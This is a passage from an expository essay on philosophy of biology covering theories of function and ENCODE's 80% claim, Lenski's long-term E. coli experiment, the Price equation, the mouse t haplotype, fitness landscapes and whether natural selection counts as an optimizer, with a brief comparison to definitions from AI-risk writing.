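A third argument is that selection could not remove harmful mutations fast enough if the exact sequence mattered in most of the genome. Each child is born with roughly 70 mutations that neither parent carried. If the sequence mattered in 80% of the genome, about 56 of these would fall where they could do harm, compared with 7 if it mattered in 10%. Selection removes harmful mutations only through deaths and failures to reproduce, and Kellis and colleagues cite an estimate that selection could maintain at most about 20% of the genome. This limit is uncertain because it depends on how many of the mutations do harm and how much harm they do.

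Kellis and colleagues all belonged to ENCODE, and their article was much more careful than the 2012 announcement. They wrote that a biochemical signature can identify DNA that may have a function but cannot prove function on its own. For example, the transcription factor GATA1 is essential at some of its binding sites but binds many others with no detectable effect. Of the sequence covered by one well-measured class of RNA, 70% produces less than about one copy per cell. Some of this RNA may be useful, but to prevent every stray transcript, a cell would need machinery that uses a lot of resources.

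Kellis and colleagues did not accept the conservation figure as final either. One control sequence near the haemoglobin genes helps switch off fetal haemoglobin in adults, yet it is barely conserved across mammals, partly because only primates make this switch. In other cases, researchers deleted large, highly conserved segments and saw no effect on the animal. Kellis and colleagues thought ENCODE's map of the genome mattered far more than any percentage.

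### Two definitions and a heart

A heart pumps blood and makes a sound, but only the pumping seems to be its function. Larry Wright tried to explain why in 1973. On his analysis, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Allen, Bekoff and Lauder point out in *Nature's Purposes* that this works only if X is a type of thing. A particular heart exists before its first beat, so the pumping that explains why it is there must have been done by earlier hearts.

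Wright's formula does not include natural selection, and the philosopher Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that it counts too many effects as functions. If a scientist notices chlorine leaking from a hose, but the gas knocks him out before he can mend it, the leak continues because it knocked him out. Knocking him out is also a consequence of the leak, so it is the leak's function under the formula.

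Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead defended the *selected-effects theory*, on which a trait's function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, which is why animals have hearts today. The sound of the heartbeat did not affect how many offspring they left, so it is not a function of the heart, even though it is useful to doctors.

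One objection is that William Harvey knew what the heart was for in the seventeenth century, long before Darwin. Neander replied that people can identify something correctly without knowing what makes the identification correct.

In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a definition of function that doesn't refer to history. On his *causal-role theory*, the function of a part is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. To explain how the body delivers oxygen, for example, a physiologist works out what the lungs, blood, vessels and heart each do, and the heart's contribution is to pump blood. One objection is that the heart's sound also has a function on this theory, because it contributes to the body's capacity to make noises. Cummins answered that an analysis is interesting only to the extent that the parts do simpler and different things from the whole, and that their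 organization is complex. By this standard, circulation is a better subject for analysis than the body's noises, but the difference is a matter of degree.

ENCODE's definition of function was looser than Cummins's, although people often blame his causal-role theory for the 80% figure. Under Cummins's theory, an activity such as a protein binding to a stretch of DNA counts as a function only if it helps to explain some capacity of the cell or the organism.

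### A stretch of repeated DNA

Nearly half of the human genome consists of recognizable repeats. The most numerous is Alu, a sequence about 300 bases long with more than a million copies. Alu is a transposable element, a sequence that can be inserted at new places in the genome. A cell transcribes Alu into RNA, and enzymes encoded by another transposable element copy the RNA back into DNA and insert it elsewhere. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022) describes most such elements as "selfish DNA", which spreads without serving any role for the organism.

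A single Alu copy that landed between two genes long ago, and that some cells occasionally transcribe, is a functional element under ENCODE's definition. If it never affected how many offspring its carriers had, it has no selected-effect function in the organism. But selection also occurred among transposable elements, because those that cells transcribed and reinserted more often became more common. The part of Alu that promotes transcription therefore has the selected effect of spreading Alu. A selected-effects theorist has to say which population the selection took place in. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* does so by defining "functional" as "selected for at the organismal level", which excludes this effect.

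On the causal-role theory, the answer depends on which capacity is being explained. The copy contributes to the genome's capacity to grow, but probably not to any capacity of the body. If a mutation lets a transcription factor bind to the copy, so that the copy helps to control a neighbouring gene, it immediately has a causal-role function in that control. It acquires a selected-effect function only once selection has favoured it for this effect. Repeats have sometimes become regulatory sequences in this way. Selection cannot favour repeats because they may be useful later, although some biologists have suggested that genomes keep so many for this reason.

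### Broken hearts, new traits and Swampman

A diseased heart that can't pump is failing to do what it is supposed to do. Millikan and Neander consider it the great strength of their theory that it can explain this. Even a useless heart is there because ancestral hearts pumped, so pumping is still its function. Cummins accepted that a part must be able to do whatever its function is, so on his view a heart that can't pump no longer has that function and, strictly speaking, doesn't malfunction. The philosopher Ron Amundson and the anatomist George Lauder, defending the causal-role theory, replied that biologists mostly identify organs by their structure and so can recognize a diseased heart without mentioning its function. Their reply explains why a diseased heart is still a heart, but explains less well why something is wrong with it, beyond its being different from other hearts.

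Defining function by past selection also causes problems, because functions change. Humans carry a broken copy of a gene that most mammals use to make vitamin C. If selection in the distant past determines the gene's function, the human copy is malfunctioning, but most biologists would say that it is a relic with no function. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that the wings of birds are for swimming, because they descend from the fins of fish.

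Godfrey-Smith proposed that a trait's function is whatever explains why selection has maintained it *recently*. On this "modern history" theory, wings are for flying and the vitamin C gene has no function. Selection has kept hearts in the population because they pump, so a diseased heart still counts as malfunctioning. The theory also fits the geneticists' methods well, since purifying selection maintains useful sequences. But "recently" remains vague. Comparisons among mammals cover about a hundred million years, while differences among living people reflect a much shorter period.

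Even if a function requires only recent selection, a trait that has just become useful does not yet have one. In the streptomycin experiment, selection had not yet favoured the resistance mutation when it first arose, so on the selected-effects theory it had no function in that first cell, although it gained one in the cell's descendants. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter avoided this result by defining a trait's function, without reference to its history, as an effect that tends to help its bearer survive. Sandra Mitchell objected that some functions can be distinguished only by their history. Her example was the poisonous monarch butterfly and the similarly coloured viceroy, which she took to be its mimic. The pattern tends to keep predators away from both, but in the monarch its function is to warn predators, and in the viceroy it is to imitate the monarch.

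In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described the most extreme case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces an exact molecular copy of a living man. The copy, Swampman, has a heart that pumps blood as well as anyone's, but he has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects theory his heart has no function. On the causal-role theory it does. Millikan thinks the example is irrelevant because she is offering a theoretical definition for use in biology, which contains no such creatures. Neander can't dismiss the example this way, since she wants to capture the concept that biologists actually use, so she denies that the heart would have a function. Her answer is harder to accept because a surgeon who met Swampman would treat his heart like any other.

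### Functions from retention

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), the philosopher Justin Garson argued that selected effects don't have to depend on reproduction, as all the examples so far do. On his theory, a trait's function is an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction *or* its differential retention within a population. His main example is the developing brain, which forms more connections between nerve cells than it keeps. Which connections last depends partly on what they do. The surviving connections don't have offspring, but on Garson's theory they gain functions because they did something that the lost ones didn't. A brain can therefore acquire new functions within one lifetime. Swampman's brain could also acquire functions this way, although his heart would still have none.

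One objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet nobody wants to say that hardness has the function of resisting waves. Garson replies that the rocks are not a population in the relevant sense, because one rock wearing away does not affect another's chances, whereas connections in the brain compete. This reply works for the beach, but it does not settle how much competition is enough or whether lasting without reproducing can count as natural selection, a question that also arises for the biosphere. The theory also does not give junk DNA a function merely for staying in the genome. To have a function, a stretch of DNA would have to outlast its rivals because of something it did.

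### DNA with no history

Molecular biologists can now make a modest counterpart of Swampman. The geneticist Sean Eddy suggested putting long random sequences into cells to see how much activity appears in DNA that evolution has not shaped. In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) approximated this experiment by reversing the order of about 101,000 bases around the human gene *HPRT1*. The reversed version kept the proportions of the four bases and the pattern of repeats, but lost the protein-coding information and the evolved regulatory sequences. They put it into yeast cells and mouse embryonic stem cells, with the normal human sequence as a control.

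In yeast, both versions had around three times as many starting points for transcription per 100,000 bases as the yeast genome has on average, and both carried a histone mark typical of active genes. Neither had evolved in yeast, and the reversed version had not evolved to do anything in any organism. Short sequences that transcription factors recognize turn up by chance in a long stretch of DNA. The reversed version had 18,191 predicted binding sites for yeast factors, according to a database, compared with 5,159 in the normal one. Some of the signs that ENCODE counted can therefore appear without any history of selection.

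The mouse cells, by contrast, did not transcribe the reversed sequence, and it acquired histone marks typical of silenced DNA. Reversing the gene had nearly quadrupled the number of places where the base C comes just before G, and these pairs might have triggered the silencing. A third version without these pairs had fewer of the silencing marks, but the cells did not transcribe it either.

This result poses a problem for the view that most human transcription is noise that a mammalian cell would make with any DNA it contains. But it doesn't show that the transcribed sequences are useful to people, because much of the genome consists of old transposable elements, some of which carry sequences that evolved to attract transcription and help the elements spread. The mouse experiment also used only one stretch of DNA in one type of cell, so it can't establish a general rule for mammals. Researchers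 have since used the inserted sequences to test Enformer, a deep-learning model that predicts the accessibility of DNA from its sequence, and its predictions had limited success.

### Keeping both theories

Amundson and Lauder wanted to use the causal-role theory in anatomy. A biologist can work out how the bones of a fossil jaw moved without knowing what selection favoured millions of years ago. Godfrey-Smith also accepts that biologists use both senses of "function", and Mitchell argues that they use one to explain how a trait contributes to what an organism does now and the other to explain why the trait is there.

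Both theories of function are useful in genetics. Someone looking for the cause of a disease needs to know what a stretch of DNA does in the patient's cells, and Kellis and colleagues note that DNA can matter to disease without being under selective constraint. Someone asking why the human genome is so large needs to know what selection has maintained. The same sequence can have a function in one sense but not the other, so no single percentage will serve both purposes.

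But accepting both theories does not support the 80% figure, because neither counts biochemical activity alone as a function. ENCODE's later definition is closer to Cummins's. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) requires biochemical activities to have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) describes nearly a million stretches of human DNA as "candidate" regulatory elements that may have such roles. Geneticists can test a candidate by deleting or altering it and seeing what changes in the cell.

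## Lenski's bacteria and the mouse t haplotype: is selection an optimizer?

An *optimizer* is a system that moves things toward states that rank high by some measure. People often describe natural selection this way, with fitness as the measure. Ayala makes nearly the same claim when he says that selection is end-directed because it increases reproductive efficiency. If they are right, a population that spends thousands of generations in the same conditions should keep getting better at reproducing in them. The biologist Richard Lenski began testing this in February 1988, and the experiment is still running.

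### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

Lenski started twelve populations from nearly identical *E. coli* cells. Each lives in a flask with ten millilitres of broth containing a little glucose. Every 24 hours, researchers move a hundredth of the culture into fresh broth, where the cells multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That takes about 6.6 doublings, so the bacteria go through about 500 generations in 75 days. Every 75 days, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so the researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it in competition with its descendants.

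*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) describes how Lenski's team measures fitness in these competitions. Six of the populations descend from a strain that can use the sugar arabinose and six from a strain that can't. On a special plate the two kinds grow into white and red colonies, so they are easy to count before and after they compete. Suppose that in one day the evolved cells multiply 160-fold and the ancestral cells 40-fold. These are 7.3 and 5.3 doublings, so the evolved cells have a relative fitness of 7.3/5.3, or about 1.38. Fitness in Lenski's experiment is therefore a ratio of growth rates in competition, not an expected number of offspring.

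In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski published the results for the first 50,000 generations. Fitness had risen quickly at first and then more and more slowly. They fitted two curves to the average across populations, with t in generations and the ancestor's fitness set at 1:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

The upper formula is a hyperbola, which levels off at 1.70. The lower one is a power law, which has no upper limit but rises extremely slowly. It gives a fitness of 1.37 after 5,000 generations, 1.70 after 50,000 and only about 2.25 after a million. The power law fitted the data better. When the team fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone, the power law also predicted the rest well, whereas the hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement.

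Lenski and colleagues then tested both formulas on new data. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples of nine populations from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. Over those 20,000 generations, the hyperbola predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% and the power law 3.9%. The average gain was 5.1%, slightly more than even the power law predicted, and all nine populations improved in both halves of the period. The samples competed against a strain from generation 40,000 instead of the original ancestor. Wiser and Lenski (2015), in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*, explain that when two competitors differ greatly in fitness, the weaker one becomes too rare to count precisely.

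The fitness curve shows no ceiling over 60,000 generations, but a very distant ceiling would produce the same curve. The slowdown in fitness gains is also hard to interpret. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, disrupted genes throughout the genome in cells from different stages of the experiment. The share of harmful mutations hardly changed over 50,000 generations, but mutations that greatly improved fitness became much rarer. One possible reason is that useful mutations help less in cells that are already fit. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that the slowing curve alone is weak evidence for this, because models in which mutations don't interact can also produce it.

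A population can gain relative fitness without doing better on its own, contrary to a common belief that *The stagnation paradox* corrects. When the evolved populations grow separately in the standard broth, they produce fewer cells than the ancestor did, although the cells are larger. They have become better at taking glucose from competitors, but the flask still contains the same amount of glucose.

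The populations reached 80,000 generations in August 2024. According to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025), the experiment then moved from Texas back to Michigan State University, where it resumed at generation 82,000 in September 2025. By then, one population's colonies had changed from white to red. At generation 80,000 a plate had one red colony among about a hundred white ones, by 80,500 about half were red, and at 80,767 all 54 colonies were. The red cells had lost the ability to use arabinose through an exact reversal of the one mutation that had distinguished the two founding strains. This loss makes no difference to a cell that lives on glucose, so the mutation almost certainly spread because it was in the same cells as another, useful one. Bacteria copy their genomes whole, so selection for one mutation also spreads any others in the same genome.

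### The citrate that most of the bacteria can't eat

The broth also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. The citrate comes from a 1950 recipe, in which it made penicillin work better. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate as food when oxygen is present. None of the twelve populations evolved a way to do so in the first 30,000 generations, but one had by generation 31,500. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the long wait. The population might have needed one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only after certain earlier ones.

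To find out, they thawed frozen cells from different points in the population's history, let them evolve again, and looked for new citrate users. None appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced some, though rarely. Blount and his co-authors concluded that by generation 20,000 the population had acquired at least one mutation that made citrate use easier to evolve.

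Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, studied the mutation that let the cells use citrate. It duplicated a piece of DNA, placing the gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. They added the same arrangement to strains from throughout the population's history. It gave a fitness advantage of only 2.2% in the cells where it originally arose, and probably about 1% in the ancestor, which is close to the smallest difference a competition experiment can detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the intervening period, and reduced fitness by more than a fifth in five of those 11.

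So weak citrate use could probably have evolved from the beginning. But early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose gave a larger advantage, and lineages with them would have displaced any weak citrate user. Some of these mutations then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations made it useful again, and by then adaptation to glucose had slowed enough for a lineage with a small advantage to survive the competition. A later mutation let the cells use all the citrate, and their descendants had taken over by generation 33,000. A breeder who knew about the citrate would have protected the early mutants, but selection favoured whatever helped most at the time, which delayed access to a much larger food supply by many thousands of generations.

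Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde think people have drawn too much from this history. In 2016, they and a colleague reported that *E. coli* can evolve citrate use within 100 generations if experimenters select for it directly. In Minnich and Hovde (2025), *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, they return to what that result implies about chance and history in evolution. The 2016 experiments show that the necessary mutations are not extraordinarily rare, but the experiments also fit the account by Leon and colleagues, in which the mutations were available and daily competition for glucose kept them from spreading.

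### The Price equation and rising fitness

Lenski's populations suggest that selection raises fitness, at least relative fitness in constant conditions. An equation that the American scientist George Price published in 1970 helps show when it must do so. The equation divides any change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to changes between parents and offspring.

Take a population with n members. Member i has a trait with the value zᵢ and leaves wᵢ offspring, whose average value for the trait is zᵢ + dᵢ. The number dᵢ is therefore the difference between parent and offspring. A bar over a letter means the average over the population. The next generation has nw̄ members, and its average is

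z̄′ = Σ wᵢ(zᵢ + dᵢ) / nw̄.

Multiplying both sides by w̄ and subtracting w̄z̄ gives

w̄(z̄′ − z̄) = [average of wz − w̄z̄] + average of wd.

The expression in brackets is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if members with more of the trait leave more offspring, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no such pattern. Writing Δz̄ for the change in the average and E for an average over parents, we get the *Price equation*:

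w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wd).

The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The other term is the part due to transmission, and it is zero if offspring match their parents on average at every level of parental fitness. The equation is exact for any population because it only divides the change into these two parts. For the same reason, it cannot predict the change without the fitnesses.

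We can check this with the mutation that has a 5% advantage. Let z be 1 for carriers and 0 for everyone else, so that z̄ is the share of carriers. When that share is 1%, the covariance is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.000495. Mean fitness is 1.0005, and copying is exact, so the share rises from 1% to about 1.05%, as before.

Now let the trait be fitness itself. In a clonal population in which each type has a fixed fitness and copies itself perfectly, d is zero and the covariance of w with w is just its variance. This leaves

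Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄.

Mean fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If half the cells leave 1 offspring on average and half leave 1.2, the mean is 1.1 and the variance 0.01, so the mean rises by about 0.009. A variance can't be negative, so under these conditions mean fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when all the remaining types are equally fit. Biologists usually trace this result to the English statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher.

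Lenski's flasks nearly meet the conditions, since the bacteria are clonal and their surroundings barely change. Mutation keeps restoring the variance that selection uses up, but it also makes the transmission part negative, because mutations that affect fitness usually reduce it. The populations have improved because the gain from selection has been larger than this loss.

### How selection can lower fitness

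The result depends on each type having a fixed fitness. In one example, members of a large clonal population meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator leaves none and the defector leaves 5. These payoffs make a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

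If q is the share of defectors, a cooperator leaves 3(1 − q) offspring on average and a defector leaves 5 − 4q. The defector's advantage is 2 − q, which is always positive, so defectors spread. The population's mean fitness is

w̄ = 3 − q − q²,

and this falls from 3 when everybody cooperates to 1 when everybody defects. If defectors start at 1% of the population, they exceed 99% after 13 generations. Nothing interferes with selection here. Fitter types replace less fit ones in every generation, and mean fitness falls because of it.

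Paul Turner and Lin Chao found these payoffs in a real organism in 1999. They grew a bacteria-infecting virus at such high density that many viruses entered each cell, where they could use proteins made by the others. Viruses evolved that took more than their share of these proteins. When surrounded by ancestral viruses, they reproduced nearly twice as well as those ancestors. A population of only the new viruses reproduced about 17% less well than the ancestors had.

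Fisher knew that the environment can get worse as a population evolves. In 1930 he published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and biologists long took it to mean that average fitness always increases, which is false. Price argued in 1972 that Fisher had claimed less, and Warren Ewens developed the same reading in 1989. On their interpretation, the theorem covers only the change that selection causes directly by altering gene frequencies, with each gene's effect on fitness held constant. Fisher attributed any other change in average fitness to the environment, which includes the other members of the population.

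The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this leaves out. When half the population defects, cooperators have a fitness of 1.5 and defectors 3, so the mean is 2.25, the variance is 0.5625, and the variance divided by the mean is 0.25. In the next generation two thirds of the population defect, and if the two types still had their old fitnesses, the mean would have risen by 0.25, to 2.5. But everyone now meets more defectors, which lowers mean fitness by 0.61, so the mean falls from 2.25 to 1.89. Fisher's theorem correctly describes the rise of 0.25, but this is only one component of the change, so the theorem does not imply that populations get fitter. For sexual organisms, the theorem uses only the part of the variance that comes from the average effects of individual genes, because mating breaks up combinations of genes in every generation.

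### The mouse *t* haplotype

The transmission part of the Price equation can also lower mean fitness. A mouse has two copies of each chromosome apart from the sex chromosomes, and normally each copy goes into half of its sperm or eggs. The *t* haplotype is a variant of about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one *t* copy and one normal copy passes *t* to 90% or more of his offspring. Genes in the *t* region make a product that disrupts swimming in all of his developing sperm, and another gene there protects only the sperm that contain it, so sperm with the normal chromosome swim badly and seldom reach the egg. Females pass *t* on at the normal rate.

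Many versions of *t* also carry a mutation that kills any embryo with two copies. A simple model shows what happens when both effects operate. Suppose that males with one *t* pass it to 95% of their offspring and that carrying a single copy does no harm. While *t* is rare, a carrier passes it to an average of 72.5% of its young when it should be 50%, so the number of carriers grows by 45% per generation. Later, more carriers mate with each other. If a share H of the adults carry *t*, then 95% of H is the chance that a sperm has it and half of H is the chance that an egg does. A share of 0.475H² of the embryos therefore inherits two copies and dies. The population settles at

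H = 1 − √(0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.77,

with 77% of adults carrying *t* and 28% of embryos dying in every generation. Before *t* arrived, none of them died from this cause.

At that point the two parts of the Price equation cancel. The *t* haplotype makes up 39% of the relevant chromosomes in adults, and biased transmission raises this to 56% in the embryos. The deaths of embryos with two copies then bring it back to 39%. Selection among mice acts against *t* in every generation but never eliminates it.

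Wild populations usually contain fewer carriers than such models predict. One reason is that female mice often mate with several males, and a carrier's damaged sperm compete poorly with another male's. The death of many embryos also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of mice, since food or space may limit it anyway. But *t* has persisted for a very long time without helping mice.

A biologist can also describe this as selection among chromosomes, with *t* as a variant that leaves more copies than its rival. On that description, the number of copies of *t* does increase for a while, but this is bad for the mouse. Anyone who calls selection an optimizer of fitness therefore has to say whose fitness it optimizes.

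### Landscapes with unreachable peaks

In 1932 the American geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a picture that still shapes how people think about selection as optimization. Each possible combination of genes is a point in a landscape, the height of the point is the combination's fitness, and neighbouring points differ by one mutation. Selection moves a population uphill, and if the landscape has only one smooth hill, the population ends at the top.

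Most landscapes have more than one peak. Suppose a cell has a fitness of 1, either of two mutations alone would reduce it to 0.95, and both together would raise it to 1.1. Selection will remove each mutation as it appears, and the population stays on its *local peak*, where any one mutation lowers fitness. Wright thought that drift in small, partly separate groups might take some of them across the valleys between peaks. The strains in which the citrate mutation was harmful had such a valley between living on glucose and living on citrate.

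The picture also requires the fitness landscape to stay fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, each type's fitness depends on how many defectors there are. Defectors are always fitter than cooperators, so selection makes them more common, but this lowers the fitness of both types and mean fitness falls.

*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), by the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev, challenges biologists' usual assumption that a population in a fixed landscape will soon reach at least a local peak. It distinguishes easy landscapes, where a population can reach a local peak in a moderate number of steps, from hard ones, where the time needed grows so fast with the number of genes that no population could ever reach one. If the number of steps doubled with each additional gene, 60 genes would require about a billion billion steps, more than the number of seconds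 since the Big Bang.

Some of his hard landscapes have only one peak and no valleys to trap a population. Every uphill path leads to that peak, but a population that acquires one useful mutation at a time can follow an enormously long path. He proved a stronger result for certain landscapes with many peaks, that no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly. This proof assumes something that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

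These results are about worst cases, and Kaznatcheev left open how common hard landscapes are in nature. He pointed to Lenski's experiment as a possible sign of one. On a hard landscape, the advantage of the next available mutation can't shrink exponentially fast, but his theory allows a slower decline, such as a power law. The bacteria could then keep improving for as long as anybody watched them, even though the landscape has a highest point. The slowing curve is only a hint, though, because it fits many different models.

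### Four definitions of an optimizer

Whether selection counts as an optimizer depends on the definition, and several of the most explicit definitions come from people who write about the risks of AI. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a numerical measure based on the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by some preference, as the one that occurred. A smaller share indicates more optimization. The score, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share, so an outcome scores one bit if the share is a half and about ten if it is a thousandth.

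For the streptomycin experiment, we can weight the outcomes by the chance of each mutation. A cell had about four chances in ten million billion of acquiring both useful mutations at once, so producing one scores about 51 bits. Much of this comes from the number of cells in a flask. Without selection, a single culture had a one-in-a-million chance of containing such a cell. Selection made it nearly certain, which adds about 20 bits.

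On this measure selection can be a powerful optimizer, and Yudkowsky has long called evolution an optimization process, though a slow and stupid one. But the score depends on how outcomes are ranked. If they are ranked by mean fitness, a population of defectors is the worst outcome, so every possible mixture is at least as good and the score is zero. The same population comes first if outcomes are ranked by the number of defectors. The measure has no rule for choosing between these rankings, and somebody who chooses the ranking after seeing the outcome can make any process look like an optimizer.

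Alex Flint tried to avoid measuring everything against a preference in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defined an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even when something disturbs it along the way. The system doesn't need a separate part that does the optimizing. The replicate populations of soil bacteria that regained their ability to swim fit this definition well. Lenski's populations also fit if the target is, for example, a relative fitness above 1.5, which takes about 14,000 generations according to the fitted power law.

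A population with defectors also qualifies, because it moves toward universal defection from any starting mixture that includes some of them, and adding more cooperators only delays this. Flint's definition thus covers many forms of selection, but it doesn't imply that the target is good for anyone or that it involves high fitness. Like Nagel's tests, it also covers the marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, which is a serious limitation for a biologist who wants to know whether selection is more like an engineer than like gravity.

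*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer much more narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible plans, outputs or the like for ones that score well on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. A chess program that compares moves by a scoring formula meets this definition, but natural selection doesn't. Lenski's flasks contain no formula for fitness, and nothing in them compares two cells before one outgrows the other. A breeder and a herd would together qualify if the breeder scored the cattle against a written standard and mated the best.

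Oddly, the same paper uses evolution as its main analogy for an optimizer that produces other optimizers. It describes evolution as selecting organisms for their genetic fitness "to a first approximation", and humans as products of that process who pursue their own aims. The analogy works if "optimizer" is used more loosely, to mean a process that behaves roughly as though it had an objective. Even that approximation fails in the prisoner's dilemma and the *t* haplotype.

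The computer scientist Leslie Valiant compared evolution with learning instead. In *Evolvability* (2009) he treated an organism as a rule for responding to circumstances, and assumed that an ideal rule gives the best response in each. Mutation produces slight variants of a rule, and selection acts on how well each performs on average. Valiant called a class of rules *evolvable* if this process gets close to the ideal with a reasonable number of organisms and generations.

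Only some rules pass this test. For example, a cell might need to make an enzyme only when certain chemicals are all present. Valiant showed that such rules are evolvable if every combination of chemicals is equally common, because a rule that is nearly right performs better than one that is badly wrong. But if the cell should make the enzyme only when an odd number of those chemicals is present, a rule that overlooks just one of them is right exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Selection can't improve such a rule step by step, so the whole rule has to arise by chance. On Valiant's account, selection is therefore a limited learner that can approach the best solution to some problems but not others. His model assumes a fixed ideal, however, so it doesn't cover cases like the prisoner's dilemma.

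Even the basic arithmetic of selection resembles learning. The formula for a type's share of the population after one generation has the same form as Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence. The type's share corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to how well that hypothesis predicted the evidence.

Watson, Mills and colleagues go further in *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015) and propose that evolution can learn how to evolve. Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argue the same in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Suppose a species has lived in a series of environments, some of which favoured long limbs and others short ones, but all of which favoured front and hind limbs of equal length. Selection could then favour links between genes that make all four limbs grow together. When the species enters an environment that favours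 a length it has never had, a single mutation can change all four limbs at once. An artificial neural network generalizes in a similar way when it has learned a pattern that old and new examples share.

This needs no foresight, since the links evolved in response to past environments. It helps only if new environments resemble the old ones in the relevant way, and Watson and colleagues acknowledge that evolved links could just as well hinder later adaptation. For example, adaptation to glucose closed the route to citrate use in many strains.

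### Mother Nature as an agent

Biologists sometimes go beyond calling selection an optimizer and speak of Mother Nature choosing the best design. Samir Okasha objects to this way of talking in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). According to Wilson's review of the book, which has the same title, Okasha distinguishes between treating the products of selection as agents and treating the process itself as one. A biologist who says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself is treating a product of selection as an agent. Okasha thinks this is often justified, but that talking about the process as an agent tends to cause confusion.

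Part of his reason is that an agent who chose by fitness would end up with high fitness, but selection may not lead to it. Okasha goes through the main attempts to show that it must, including Wright's landscapes and Fisher's theorem, and finds that each depends on assumptions that real populations don't always meet. He concludes that theory gives no general justification for saying that selection maximizes fitness. Biologists have to find out by observation whether a particular trait is close to the best available.

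Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent is that its traits serve a single overall end, which he calls *unity of purpose*. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, stop the plant from making pollen. A plant passes on its mitochondria through its seeds and not its pollen, so these genes gain if the plant puts more into seeds. Most of its other genes can be passed on through both, so they lose one of their two routes into the next generation. Male sterility is not a goal of the plant, although Okasha allows that it may be called a goal of the mitochondrial genes.

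Mother Nature would be in a worse position than the plant, because in every generation of mice with the *t* haplotype she would favour *t* in the sperm and remove it from the embryos.

Wilson thinks unity of purpose is too strict a requirement if a single exception rules it out, because almost every organism contains some genes that spread at the expense of the rest. He points out that people remain agents despite much inner conflict, and suggests that unity comes in degrees. Most organisms would then have enough unity, because their genes are passed on through the same sperm and eggs and so nearly always gain or lose together. The idea gives less support to the claim that natural selection has unity of purpose, because selection has no such shared route and acts separately on every population and on every kind of thing that leaves copies.

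## Sex ratios in parasitic wasps: organisms as fitness maximizers

Organisms produced by natural selection might behave as if they were trying to maximize their own fitness, even though selection does not always raise the fitness of a population. One of the best cases for this view is *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of flies. The larvae eat the pupa, and the adults emerge together and mate beside it. The males have short wings and stay there, while the mated females fly off to find new hosts. A female who lays alone produces about one son in every ten offspring. When several females lay in the same place, they produce a larger share of sons, and a short calculation predicts roughly how much larger.

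### Fisher's equal ratio and Hamilton's exception

Most species produce about as many sons as daughters. Fisher explained this in 1930, starting from the fact that every offspring has one father and one mother. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so a mother who produces extra sons will have extra grandchildren. Genes for producing sons then spread until males are no longer scarce. The same happens with daughters when females are scarce, and the ratio settles at one to one.

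The argument holds even if most males never mate, because the successful ones raise the average. *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (Hamilton, 1967) illustrates this with bark beetles. In some species, a male cuts a chamber in a tree and attracts as many as eight females. A few males could fertilize all the females, yet half the young are male, and many of them die without mating. In other species, the young mate with their siblings before leaving the wood where they grew up. These species produce few males, which can't fly and are often blind. If selection favoured whatever ratio let a population grow fastest, both kinds of beetle should produce few males.

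Fisher had assumed that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton modeled *local mate competition*, in which males compete only with other males born in the same place, many of them their brothers. He assumed that n mated females settle on each patch and lay equal numbers of eggs. Their offspring mate at random within the patch, the males die there, and the mated females leave to find new patches.

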